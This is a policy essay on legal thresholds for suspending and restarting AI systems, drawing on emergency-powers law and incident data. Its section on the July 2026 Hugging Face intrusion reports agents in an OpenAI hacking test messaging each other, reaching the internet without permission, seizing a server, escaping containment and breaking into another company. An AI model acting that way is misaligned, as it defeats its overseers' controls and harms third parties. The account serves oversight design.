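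**20 March.** A second repair passes the test. The agent gets its email access back that afternoon, and nobody has to vote again.

Most suspensions should end that way. The escalating threshold matters if the second repair and all later ones fail. On 8 May the minister needs 60 votes and gets 74. On 8 July he needs 70 and gets 66, so the order lapses even though almost two thirds of the legislature voted to keep it.

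Ackerman's timetable would still let the minister act alone for another week. If he could issue a new one-week order every Monday, the votes would do little to limit him. One solution is to apply South Africa's rule on detention, which would require him to show a court good cause before stopping the agent again on the same grounds.

The 66 members who lost still have the simple majority needed to pass an ordinary law, with hearings and amendments, against giving such agents access to email. The minority can therefore block the quick procedure but not a considered rule. If a danger persists for four months, it probably needs a permanent rule anyway.

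This timetable is too slow for AI suspensions. Two months is short for a national emergency, but a software company's customers may leave before the second vote. The suspension of Fable lasted nineteen days, so legislators would have voted on it only once, about a week in. AI suspensions need more frequent review, but legislators can't debate every faulty product every two weeks.

A standing panel could vote on renewals instead. If twelve members had to renew an order every two weeks, Ackerman's percentages would require seven votes the first time, then eight, nine and ten at the next three renewals. At the fourth vote, six weeks after the first, three members could end the order by refusing to renew it. A small panel can meet at short notice and learn the subject, but a government could more easily fill it with allies, so the opposition and the courts would need to appoint some of its members.

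### Will a frightened legislature agree to anything?

David Cole, in *The Priority of Morality* (2004), doubts that legislators would provide much of a check on emergency powers. During the Second World War, Congress repeatedly voted money for the camps in which the government interned Japanese Americans. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, it passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded powers of search and detention. Cole argues that this happens because politicians suffer more politically for failing to prevent an attack than for violating the rights of innocent people.

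The same incentive would apply to AI. Voters may blame a legislator who votes to restart a model if criminals use it to attack a hospital the next week, but few would blame him for keeping it off for another month.

Ackerman expects the government to win the first vote, because a majority will support it immediately after an attack whatever civil libertarians say. He thinks little is lost if they vote with the majority. His argument depends on the later votes. A legislator who has voted for the emergency twice has proved that he takes the danger seriously, and can then say that it has gone on long enough. In his reply, Ackerman adds that people harmed by the emergency will keep complaining to the politicians who have to renew it.

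Ackerman also counted potential dissenters in the House of Representatives that passed the PATRIOT Act. Using the American Civil Liberties Union's scorecard of fifteen votes, he found 150 members who had sided with the organisation at least 70% of the time, and 115 who had at least 80% of the time. If all 435 members vote, 131 opponents can defeat an extension that needs 70%, and 88 can defeat one that needs 80%, so both groups were large enough. But the scorecard covered many issues, and he could not show that those members would have voted against an extension while the public was still afraid.

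Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge raised a further objection in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). Citing Cass Sunstein's research on how groups talk themselves into more extreme positions, they suggested that the search for a large majority could lead doubters to go along. Ackerman answered that Sunstein had studied juries, whose members are new to such decisions, while politicians deal every day with people trying to persuade them. The distinction is fair, but experienced politicians also follow their parties.

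Cole also points out that Congress has passed laws to limit emergency powers before and then failed to use them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to meet every six months to consider whether a declared emergency should end, and by 2004 it had never done so. But this partly supports Ackerman, because his scheme ends an emergency when Congress does nothing, while the 1976 act lets it continue. Even a timid legislature would have to vote openly, and by growing majorities, to extend the powers.

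On the whole, Ackerman is more convincing about the third or fourth vote, and Cole about the first. The first vote matters more for AI, because most of the harm from a mistaken suspension may come within weeks. Cole made the same complaint about detention, arguing that officials would arrest most people before the escalating threshold had any effect. He had also represented detainees, and judges had freed eleven of his clients whom Congress would not help. That supports giving the developer, and probably its customers, a court hearing within days.

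Cole's last objection is harder to answer. If 21% of members can end an emergency, the outcome depends on their judgement, and people can deny a danger as irrationally as they can panic about one. Legislators could still pass an ordinary law, but that helps only if they can pass it in time. A law could keep a reversible restriction in place for two more weeks after a failed vote while the majority drafts a permanent rule, but each such exception makes it easier for officials to prolong an emergency.

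Cole also thinks different powers need different time limits. Ackerman prefers a single vote on all the emergency powers every two months, because separate votes would make it harder for the public to see who was responsible. An AI law could follow Cole without much confusion. A total shutdown might need renewal after a week, and a block on one capability after a month, since the block does less harm.

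### Limits already in force for digital systems

Regulators of data, platforms and internet names already work under rules of this kind.

In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets a national privacy authority impose measures immediately, without the usual consultation with its counterparts. The measures can apply only in its own country and for no more than three months. The authority must send its reasons to the other authorities without delay. If it wants a final measure urgently, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, for a binding decision within two weeks.

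The Board normally needs two thirds of its members to settle a dispute between authorities at the first attempt, but only a simple majority in an urgent case. So one authority can act alone briefly in a small area, but a wider or lasting measure needs a collective decision.

In 2023, for example, the authority in Norway, which applies the regulation although it is outside the Union, banned Meta for three months from some advertising based on tracking people's behaviour. Before the ban expired, the Board instructed Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta, to impose one across the European Economic Area. Because its ban was temporary, the Norwegian authority had a reason to involve other regulators quickly.

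Article 36 of the Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. If there is a serious threat to public security or public health in the Union or a significant part of it, the European Commission can order one of these services to assess whether it is contributing to the threat and to take proportionate measures. The Commission can do so only if a board of national regulators recommends it, and the board must vote within 48 hours of its chair's request.

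The platform chooses the measures itself, which makes it harder for officials to use a crisis to dictate what people may say online. The Commission must publish its decision and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The required actions can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the board recommends it. Like the platform, a model developer could choose between measures such as a classifier, a rollback and a suspension, provided someone independent checked the result.

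The third example comes from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private organisation that coordinates the domain name system through contracts with the companies that run it. Its board can impose a temporary policy on those companies if two thirds of its members agree that the stability or security of the system requires it immediately. The policy must be as narrow as feasible, and the board must explain its reasons and start the ordinary policy-making process at once. The board must reaffirm the policy every 90 days, and the policy lapses after a year unless the ordinary process has made it permanent.

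ICANN used the power in May 2018, days before the data protection regulation took effect, to adopt a temporary policy that let companies hide much of the personal information in the public register of domain owners. The board renewed the policy on schedule, and it expired a year later. By then ICANN's policy-making community had agreed on recommendations, but the detailed rules weren't ready. ICANN adopted an interim policy that required companies to keep following the same measures, and the full replacement took effect only in August 2025.

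The one-year cap worked in that it forced a collective decision, which an open-ended order might never have done, but it could not make people finish difficult work within a year. Ackerman feared a similar problem with Poland's fixed limit, although ICANN found a lawful way around the gap.

### Two proposals for AI

The Atlantic Council's proposal, published after Fable returned, would require the executive branch to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending public access to a widely used model. The commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

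The proposal would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess models, and the export-control bureau behind the June order could restrict a model only on the basis of the centre's written finding. The government would publish the criteria beforehand, including how to distinguish a bug that a developer can patch from a national-security emergency. Both offices belong to the Commerce Department, so the same Secretary would still oversee them. The centre is also underfunded and has no confirmed director.

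In June, the requirement to find broad, ongoing harm would have mattered more than the expiry date. The order would have expired after thirty days, on 12 July, eleven days after Fable had returned. The harm requirement might have prevented the order altogether, since officials alleged a dangerous capability but disclosed no actual damage. Whether that would have been good depends on who was right about the bypass. If the cyber weapon was real, officials would have had to wait for somebody to use it, so a reproduced, serious and imminent danger should also be enough to justify an order. The proposal also doesn't require another body to approve a renewal.

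State emergency laws often cover any "man-made" disaster and let governors suspend regulations or commandeer property. The Cato Institute's essay proposes limits on using these laws for AI incidents. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A laboratory's own warning would not be enough without outside scrutiny. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also have a fixed duration, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

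This proposal is stronger on renewal and scope than the Atlantic Council's, and it could be triggered before anyone is hurt. Neither proposal sets out how a developer would prove that a system is ready to restart. Nor does the federal bill or the Californian report. An expiry date is a poor substitute for that proof because it can keep a repaired model off for weeks or let a dangerous one restart.

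| Design | Trigger | Who decides | How to contest it | Expiry | Renewal | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | Terrorist attack that kills many people and threatens more | Executive | Courts, in a limited role | One week, or two at most | Legislature: majority, then 60%, 70% and 80% | Powers end when a vote fails |
| South Africa, section 37 | Threat to the life of the nation | Whoever an Act of Parliament empowers | Any competent court | 21 days | Assembly: majority, then 60%, for up to three months each | Powers end when a vote fails |
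| Data protection regulation, Article 66 | Urgent need to protect people's rights | One national authority | National courts | Three months at most | European board can adopt an urgent decision | No test set |
| Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Serious threat to public security or health | Commission, on regulators' recommendation | European Union courts | Three months at most | Commission, on regulators' recommendation | Commission can revoke the measures |
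| ICANN temporary policy | Immediate threat to stability or security | Two thirds of the board | ICANN's review procedures | Date set by the board | Board, every 90 days, for one year at most | Lapses unless made permanent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary, then appeals court | None | Not needed | No procedure |
| California report | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | State officials, if the developer can't or won't act | Court, after the order takes effect | When imminent danger passes | Not specified | Officials lift the order; no test set |
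| Atlantic Council | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Export-control bureau, on the testing centre's finding | Published appeal process | 30 days | New evidence; no separate body named | Not specified |
| Cato Institute | Objective, verifiable findings | Governor | Not specified | About 14 days unless ratified, then a fixed period | Legislature, with new evidence | Not specified |

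## Is a late stop or a mistaken stop the costlier error?

The four views disagree first about which error people should fear more. A late stop comes after avoidable harm or not at all, and a mistaken stop interrupts a system when no danger justified it. Posner and Vermeule, who want judges to defer to officials in a crisis, worry mostly about late stops, while Thierer and Cole worry mostly about mistaken ones. People who would leave the decision to developers expect fewer errors of both kinds.

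Suppose an official can stop a system now or deliberate first, and that deliberation would show whether the danger was real. Acting first is worthwhile when:

p·h·t > (1 − p)·c·r

The left side is the expected harm from waiting. It multiplies p, the chance that the danger is real, by h, the harm the system does per hour, and t, the hours that deliberation takes. The right side is the expected loss from a mistaken stop, where c is what users and others lose per hour and r is the number of hours before somebody reverses the stop.

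Which error costs more can depend on how quickly a mistaken stop is reversed, even when the alarm and the danger are the same. In an invented example, the chance of real danger is 20%, the harm would be $5 million an hour, and deliberation takes 48 hours. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.2 × $5 million × 48, or $48 million. A mistaken stop costs users $1 million an hour. If a reviewer would reverse it in a day, its expected cost is 0.8 × $1 million × 24, or about $19 million, so the official should act first. If the reversal would take 19 days, as long as Fable was off the market, the expected cost is about $365 million, and the official should wait. The two expected costs are equal when the review takes 60 hours.

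By the same inequality, acting first is justified when the chance of danger is at least cr/(ht + cr). This threshold is 9% with a one-day review and 66% with a nineteen-day review, so faster review justifies acting first at a lower chance of danger.

If reviewing a stop takes as long as deliberating beforehand would have, the official only has to compare the hourly harms, and with these figures should stop the system whenever the chance of danger is above one in six. But reviews tend to run longer, because once the system is off, the official no longer faces a danger that grows by the hour, and only the users are losing anything. A court deadline or an expiry date restores some of the pressure on the official to decide quickly.

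### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that harm builds up evenly and can be measured in money. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, nearly all the harm may follow from one hour of use. A better formula for that case would replace h·t with the chance of the catastrophe during deliberation, multiplied by its full cost. Suppose that chance is 5% if the danger is real, and the catastrophe would cost $10 billion. With p still at 20%, waiting has an expected cost of $100 million. That easily justifies a stop with a one-day review, but still not one that would last 19 days if mistaken. A mistaken stop can also do irreversible harm if it cuts off a hospital.

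Often nobody knows p. In June, there was no record of similar cases from which to estimate the odds that the bypass of Fable's safeguards was dangerous. Quick review helps here too, because an official who puts the odds of danger at 10% and a colleague who puts them at 70% can both support a stop with a one-day review, but they will disagree about one that may last 19 days.

The formula also treats each alarm separately. An official who acts on every alarm with a 20% chance of being real will be wrong four times out of five. With the invented figures, this is still a good policy, because acting on five alarms would cause about $96 million in losses from mistaken stops and avert $240 million of harm. But c would not stay at $1 million an hour. Customers who had needlessly lost a service four times would leave it or find ways around the stop, and a hostile competitor might start provoking alarms.

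### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The largest body of evidence on stops comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms that a non-profit maintains. He used the May 2026 version, which contained 1,480 incidents since 2003. He developed his questions on 80 incidents, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer those questions for the other 1,400. Perez settled disagreements by rules he fixed in advance and judged many of the hard cases himself.

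He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

Private organisations stopped the system in 76 of the other 241 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day. Platforms and cloud providers cut it off in another 34. Government agencies or executives ordered 58 stops, including the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and courts ordered 41. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, accounted for only 32. Private decisions and public orders were almost equally common, at 110 and 99.

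The 80% is not a count of late stops. Perez did not count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The crash took moments, so no committee or minister could have intervened, however low the threshold. Somebody does have time to stop a biased scoring system that courts use for years.

Perez therefore also asked whether a stop had been possible. He found no incident in which it was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. He classed another 506 as legal gaps, where the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or compel their use. The remaining 126 were technical gaps, where someone would have had to build the means. The proportion of legal to technical gaps varied greatly with the kind of harm.

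| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The pattern also changes with how independently the system acts. Authority was the missing element in 87% of the gaps for ordinary tools, 58% for systems that assist a human decision, and 14% for agents, which carry out several steps with little supervision. A law that lets officials order a stop would therefore do little about agents unless it also required companies to build the means of stopping them, as the House bill would.

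A lower approval threshold could help most directly in the 340 cases where a stop was available but unused. But Perez did not record whether anyone in those cases had proposed a stop and failed to win agreement. People may not have noticed the harm, or may not have cared. Stops can go unused even when no agreement is needed. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to and a pilot can make that decision alone.

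People stopped 32% of the 120 agents in the sample, compared with 23% of decision aids and 18% of ordinary tools. Perez can't tell whether people stopped agents more often because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous.

These results have serious limits. The database contains only reported incidents, and a company that quietly stops a system before it hurts anyone has little reason to report it, so the true share of dangerous systems that people stop could be much higher than 20%. Deepfakes and other visible harms are probably over-represented, and half the incidents date from 2024 or later. The data end before both the Fable order and the attack on Hugging Face.

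The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but they would have agreed roughly 63% of the time by chance, because the right answer was usually "nothing". They agreed 60% of the time on whether a stop had been possible, compared with about 41% expected by chance. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed the coding of five.

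The results about missing authority are the weakest, because they depend on a judgment about a stop that never happened, and Perez has no figure for how often the two models agreed on that judgment. He also classified deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that platforms mainly lacked a legal duty to remove them. Someone who thinks reliable screening is technically impossible would move many of those cases to the other category. Part of the large contrast between physical and other harms comes from that choice.

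### The Hugging Face incident, from warning to disclosure

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a late stop that can be traced almost hour by hour. OpenAI was internally testing the hacking abilities of the agents responsible, with some safeguards switched off. It published the dates in a technical report on 26 August.

| Date (UTC) | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | Early warning |
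| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the hacking test. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run | Detection |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared software server, and take it offline | Partial containment |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Harm |
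| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | Disclosure by the victim |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises a new alert | Detection |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | Containment |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | Attribution |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | Disclosure |
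| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible | Further containment |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models | Further containment |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and reported on 27 July that it had counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

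OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck. Its responders found some Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. They learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies had been separately investigating the same event.

The first break-in at Hugging Face came 14 days after the June alert, and responders began stopping the runs 22 days after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

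### Which delays a lower threshold would have shortened

The June delay happened because the on-call staff looked at the alert and wrongly thought the test could continue. They had the power to stop the run, and the threshold for doing so was already about as low as it can be. There is no sign that anybody proposed stopping the run and was outvoted, so the delay had little to do with votes.

Letting any one of several teams pause the test might have helped. Another team had seen the agents' messages a month earlier, but the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand their significance in early July. The team that knew most might have paused the test if it had been able to, but it would have needed to recognise the danger. Sharing what it knew with the on-call staff might have worked just as well.

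Stopping that run would also have been cheap, because no customer depended on it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a day's pause would have cost OpenAI $480,000 in idle computers and lost time, and that a break-in would have done $10 million of damage. A pause would have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above about 5%. An organisation can justify stopping its own experiments on weak evidence, so this case is a poor guide to when to stop a product that hospitals use.

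The restart on 7 July looks like the bigger mistake. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but it resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight. A higher threshold for restarting, such as requiring agreement from someone outside the testing team, might have prevented the attack. That person would have asked how agents that were supposed to be isolated had managed to cooperate. Even that might have failed, since the agents escaped the second time through a fault nobody knew about.

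A lower threshold for stopping would have helped most clearly on 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the new alert, and in that time agents gained much deeper control of OpenAI's own systems. If one person had been expected to pause the test first and investigate afterwards, most of that delay could have been avoided. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by then, so the benefit would have gone to OpenAI.

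OpenAI plans to build a system that ends a test automatically, without anyone's approval, if the staff it alerts don't respond quickly. The company also plans to make clear who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests its staff had some doubt about this in July.

OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to discover its own role. No threshold would have shortened that delay, but better monitoring might have. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

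Most of the evidence about the warnings also comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the two decisions that matter most for choosing a threshold, the June decision to carry on and the slow response on 19 July.

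### What a mistaken stop costs

Perez's study and the Hugging Face timeline are evidence about late stops, but neither measures the losses from a mistaken stop, so they can't show which error is worse overall. A catalogue of AI harms wouldn't normally include a mistaken stop, because the system that was switched off was harmless.

For the Fable order, r was nineteen days, but c is much harder to work out. Anthropic's lost sales would be a poor measure, because a programmer who moved to a rival model for two weeks may have lost very little, while a cyber-defender who relied on Mythos may have had no substitute. A better estimate would require comparing what users achieved with and without the system. It would also require settling whether the stop was mistaken, which people still dispute.

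The right threshold for stopping a machine depends on how much harm a late or mistaken stop would do. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, for example, although a sudden halt can injure riders. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

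In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his neck. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that people need to know they are allowed to stop a machine, as well as being able to.

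A chemical plant needs a stricter rule because an abrupt stop can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A similar rule would suit an AI system that other services depend on, since many people could recommend a stop and one trained person could order it immediately.

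The company would also have to check who was ordering a stop, because if anyone could trigger one, attackers could use it against the system's users. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

On this evidence, a company should stop an internal test at the first serious warning, because a mistaken stop there does little harm. For a product in wide use, the evidence does not support a general answer. It would be safer to begin with a narrow stop, such as disabling one tool, and review it within a day or two.

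Preparation can also make a mistaken stop cheaper. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep enough service running to triage patients or authorise payments when an AI system goes down. He finds no such duty in existing continuity law or in the AI laws he surveyed. Suppose backups cut users' losses in the first example from $1 million an hour to $100,000. The expected cost of a mistaken nineteen-day stop would then fall from $365 million to about $36 million. This is less than the $48 million expected cost of waiting, so the official could stop the system first even if the review is slow.

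## Do emergency powers end when the emergency does?

The four views also differ on how long an emergency power would last. People who expect officials to give up a temporary power once the danger has passed can let a single official use it on weak evidence, while people who expect officials to keep it will want to know beforehand who can take it away.

No law on AI emergencies has been in force long enough to answer this question, so the evidence comes from public emergencies such as wars, epidemics and foreign crises. It shows fairly well how officials behave when they can renew their own powers. It is a weaker guide to how long an AI model would stay suspended, because the model's paying customers would complain, whereas many people under emergency sanctions are foreigners without a vote.

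### Who can end a national emergency

In the early 1970s the United States was still under a national emergency declared in 1933, and a Senate committee counted about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extra powers in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to the House Manual, the act ended the powers based on existing declarations two years later. It also set a procedure for new declarations.

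A president declares an emergency by sending Congress a proclamation, and must name the laws he intends to use. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), the declaration ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, so the president can both declare an emergency and renew it.

Under the 1976 act, a simple majority in each chamber of Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court removed that check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, immigration officials had suspended a student's deportation, and the House of Representatives had voted to reinstate it. The justices held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president, who may veto it. Congress then amended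 the act to match. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, points out that ending an emergency over a president's veto now takes two thirds of each chamber.

With every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could once end an emergency, but now a president can keep one going with the support of 34 senators.

In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate 59 to 41. Under the original act, those votes would have ended the emergency within a month of its declaration. But Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him got 248 votes, 38 short of two thirds. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021, and Trump declared it again on his first day back in office.

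Congress has a fast procedure for these votes. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes how a simple majority can bring a resolution to a final vote in each chamber, so opponents can't filibuster it. But a majority that supports the president can suspend the procedure. In March 2025 the House voted that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against Trump's new tariff emergencies, so the deadline that would have forced a vote stopped approaching.

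### Forty-eight emergencies

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, keeps the best record of what followed, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. It lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. On that date 47 were clearly in force, because presidents had renewed 44 within the past year and the other three were less than a year old. Trump declared one more on 26 August, over threats to the electricity grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). That brings the number in force to 48 if none has lapsed since June.

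The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran, and is now 47 years old. Trump renewed it on 3 November 2026. He explained in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (White House, 2026) that relations with Iran had not yet normalised and that the two countries were still carrying out agreements made in January 1981. Twenty-four of the emergencies in force in June were more than ten years old.

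The list shows 34 emergencies as over. Presidents ended 32 of them, one expired, and Congress ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Several of the 32 were replaced by a new declaration on the same subject. Biden opposed Congress's resolution, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes, but he signed it and had already planned to end the emergency a month later. The House had passed it by 229 votes to 197, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The remaining ten entries show neither an ending nor a current renewal.

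### Why renewal becomes a habit

Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, described this habit in an article about the sanctions that followed the September 2001 attacks. She wrote that nobody decided the sanctions should be permanent, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic" (quoted in Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Cole's point that politicians fear blame for an attack applies here too, and a renewal takes only a few paragraphs to write.

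Officials also renew emergency orders that have much shorter expiry dates. In May 2025 the Energy Secretary ordered a coal plant in Michigan, due to close within days, to keep running for up to 90 days. He renewed the order in August and November. POWER, a trade magazine, counts more than 40 broadly similar federal emergency orders and extensions since that May. These orders may be the closest parallel to an AI stop order, since one cabinet member tells a company how to operate a particular system.

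Presidents also use old emergencies for new purposes. The emergency over Venezuela began in 2015 with sanctions on people connected with the situation there. In March 2025 Trump used it to threaten tariffs on any country that bought Venezuelan oil. In October 2023 Biden used another 2015 emergency, over foreign hackers, in his executive order on AI, as part of a plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the hacking emergency remains in force.

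### Michigan and Pennsylvania after COVID-19

Two American states changed these rules during the pandemic. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency on 10 March 2020. A 1976 state law let the emergency last 28 days unless the legislature extended it. The legislature extended it to 30 April, then refused to extend it again. That day, Whitmer ended the emergency and immediately declared a new one over the same pandemic. She also relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit.

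The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against her on 2 October 2020. All seven justices agreed that the 1976 law gave her no authority after 30 April. A majority of four to three also held that the 1945 law unconstitutionally gave the governor the legislature's power. The ruling came five months after the disputed declaration, which would be a long wait for the users of a suspended AI system.

Many of the restrictions continued anyway. Within days, Michigan's health department issued similar rules on masks and gatherings under the public health code, and it kept some in place until June 2021. The legislature repealed the 1945 law in July 2021 by approving a citizens' petition, which Whitmer could not veto.

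In June 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end Governor Tom Wolf's COVID-19 declaration, but the state's Supreme Court held, as in *Chadha*, that the resolution had to go to the executive for signature or veto. Legislators then put two constitutional amendments to the voters, who narrowly approved them in May 2021. A declaration now lapses after 21 days unless both chambers extend it, and simple majorities in both can end it sooner. The governor also can't declare a new emergency on substantially the same facts without the legislature's approval, which rules out what Whitmer tried.

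| Rule | Who can begin an emergency | Who can continue it | Who can end it against the executive's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US act as passed in 1976 | President | President, every year | Majority of both chambers |
| US act after *Chadha* | President | President, every year | Two thirds of both chambers |
| Michigan's 1976 law | Governor | Majority of both chambers, after 28 days | Lapses without a vote |
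| Pennsylvania before the amendments | Governor | Governor, every 90 days | Two thirds of both chambers |
| Pennsylvania since May 2021 | Governor | Majority of both chambers, after 21 days | Majority of both chambers |

Pennsylvania's legislators used the new power within weeks to end the COVID-19 declaration. That August they also let lapse an opioid addiction emergency that Wolf had kept renewing since January 2018. The acting health secretary then ordered masks in schools under an ordinary disease-control law, but the state Supreme Court struck the order down in December 2021. In both states, officials turned to another statute when the emergency ended, but a court stopped them only in Pennsylvania.

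The amendments clearly shortened emergencies. It is harder to tell if they improved the handling of emergencies, because addiction was still a problem when the opioid declaration lapsed. Critics think such limits can leave a governor unable to act, which is a reasonable concern if legislators are slow to pass a permanent law.

### What comparisons between countries can tell

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of the cross-country research on emergency powers. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), they built an index from the texts of national constitutions. The index is based on who may declare an emergency, whose approval they need, and what powers the executive then gains.

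Bjørnskov and Voigt applied this approach to natural disasters in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency had more deaths after disasters of similar severity. Basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. The two researchers had not expected the higher death tolls, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

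The 2020 article *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* found that governments declared emergencies more often after more terrorist attacks and less often in election years. Repression generally increased after a declaration. The drop in election years suggests that leaders expect voters to dislike emergencies, so political pressure can restrain leaders even where the law does not.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021). They found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. That is a relative figure, so if four democracies in a hundred would otherwise decline in a given year, seven would decline under an emergency and 93 would not.

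The pandemic let researchers compare many governments' responses to the same threat at the same time. Magnus Lundgren and colleagues examined 180 countries in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020). Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when others in their region had done so, and poorly prepared weak democracies were especially likely to declare one. National death tolls did not significantly predict declarations, probably because many governments acted before the virus had spread.

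These studies can't show that easy emergency powers cause the harm. A civil conflict can lead a government both to declare an emergency and to arrest its critics. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step. Countries with violent histories may also write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions. Statistical controls adjust only for differences that researchers can measure.

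These studies apply only loosely to AI. Many constitutions let a head of state suspend rights during an emergency, while American presidents get most of their emergency powers from ordinary statutes (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). An order to switch off one software feature is much milder than using either kind of power. None of the studies isolates the effect of the majority needed to renew an emergency, which is the question that matters most for a renewal rule.

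### Are the old emergencies harmless?

Defenders of the American system can reply that the count of 48 exaggerates the problem. Most of the emergencies were declared to freeze the assets of particular foreigners or restrict dealings with particular governments. North Korea still has nuclear weapons, so renewing the sanctions against it each year may be sensible. Few Americans notice these measures, and Congress may leave them alone because it agrees with them.

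Courts have also stopped some of the broader uses of emergency powers. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the main statute behind these emergencies does not authorise tariffs, and Trump ended the tariffs that depended on it. The ruling left the underlying emergency declaration over trade deficits in place, and he renewed it a month later.

The reply is right about most individual sanctions, but it is less convincing about the system as a whole, because Congress can put routine measures into ordinary law. After the previous export control statute expired, the US government ran its export controls under an emergency from 2001 until 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which is part of the legal basis for the order against Fable. Trump renewed the 2001 emergency as recently as August 2025.

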